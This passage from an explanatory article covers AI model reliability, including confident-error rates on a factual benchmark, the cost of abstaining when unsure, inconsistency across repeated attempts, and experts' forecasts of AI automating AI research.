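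Confident error has been much more persistent. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising what they don't know. The scores on AA-Omniscience fit this. In late 2025 the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36 per cent right and had a net score of 4.8, so it must have got about 31 per cent wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, so about 12 per cent were wrong.

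| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong answers as a share of all not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable's users see far fewer wrong answers. But when the model doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the new edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, and the facts Fable lacks may be especially easy to get wrong.

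Other developers' models behave differently. When two versions of Gemini 4 did not have the right answer, they gave a wrong one only 4 per cent of the time. They may detect gaps in their knowledge more accurately, or they may have a lower threshold for declining to answer. A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. The next lowest rate, 8 per cent, came from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

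A model that withholds answers when its confidence is low will also withhold some correct ones, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5 per cent. They based the simulation on results from older models, and they conjecture that this limit on separating right answers from wrong ones is fundamental.

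Later models are also still inconsistent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scores 92.4 per cent on a new Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. This is a much harder standard than being right on average. A model with a 99 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. An expert who is satisfied after trying a question once may miss a failure that a colleague sees the next day.

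Confident error and inconsistency can turn up on any subject, so they are the criticisms an expert can most safely apply to other fields. The claim that a model will sometimes state a falsehood with complete assurance has held across subjects and several generations of models. A criticism such as "it can't do the calculations in my field" may be wrong about another field or the next release.

Some critics now question AI's broader abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so a criticism can remain true but matter less than its author expected.

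### How long the remaining limits might last

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In November, after watching the progress in mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models excel, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. Models that are good at AI research could then improve their successors in fields where results are hard to measure.

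Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance that such a feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He doubts that better software could keep accelerating progress for long enough if computing power and data stayed fixed. The other speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 per cent. He expects many of AI's current limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once AI has taken over the research.

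Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even on this slower forecast, dismissing AI because it can't fold a shirt may soon be out of date, though the objection that it can't do every part of someone's job could remain true for many more years.
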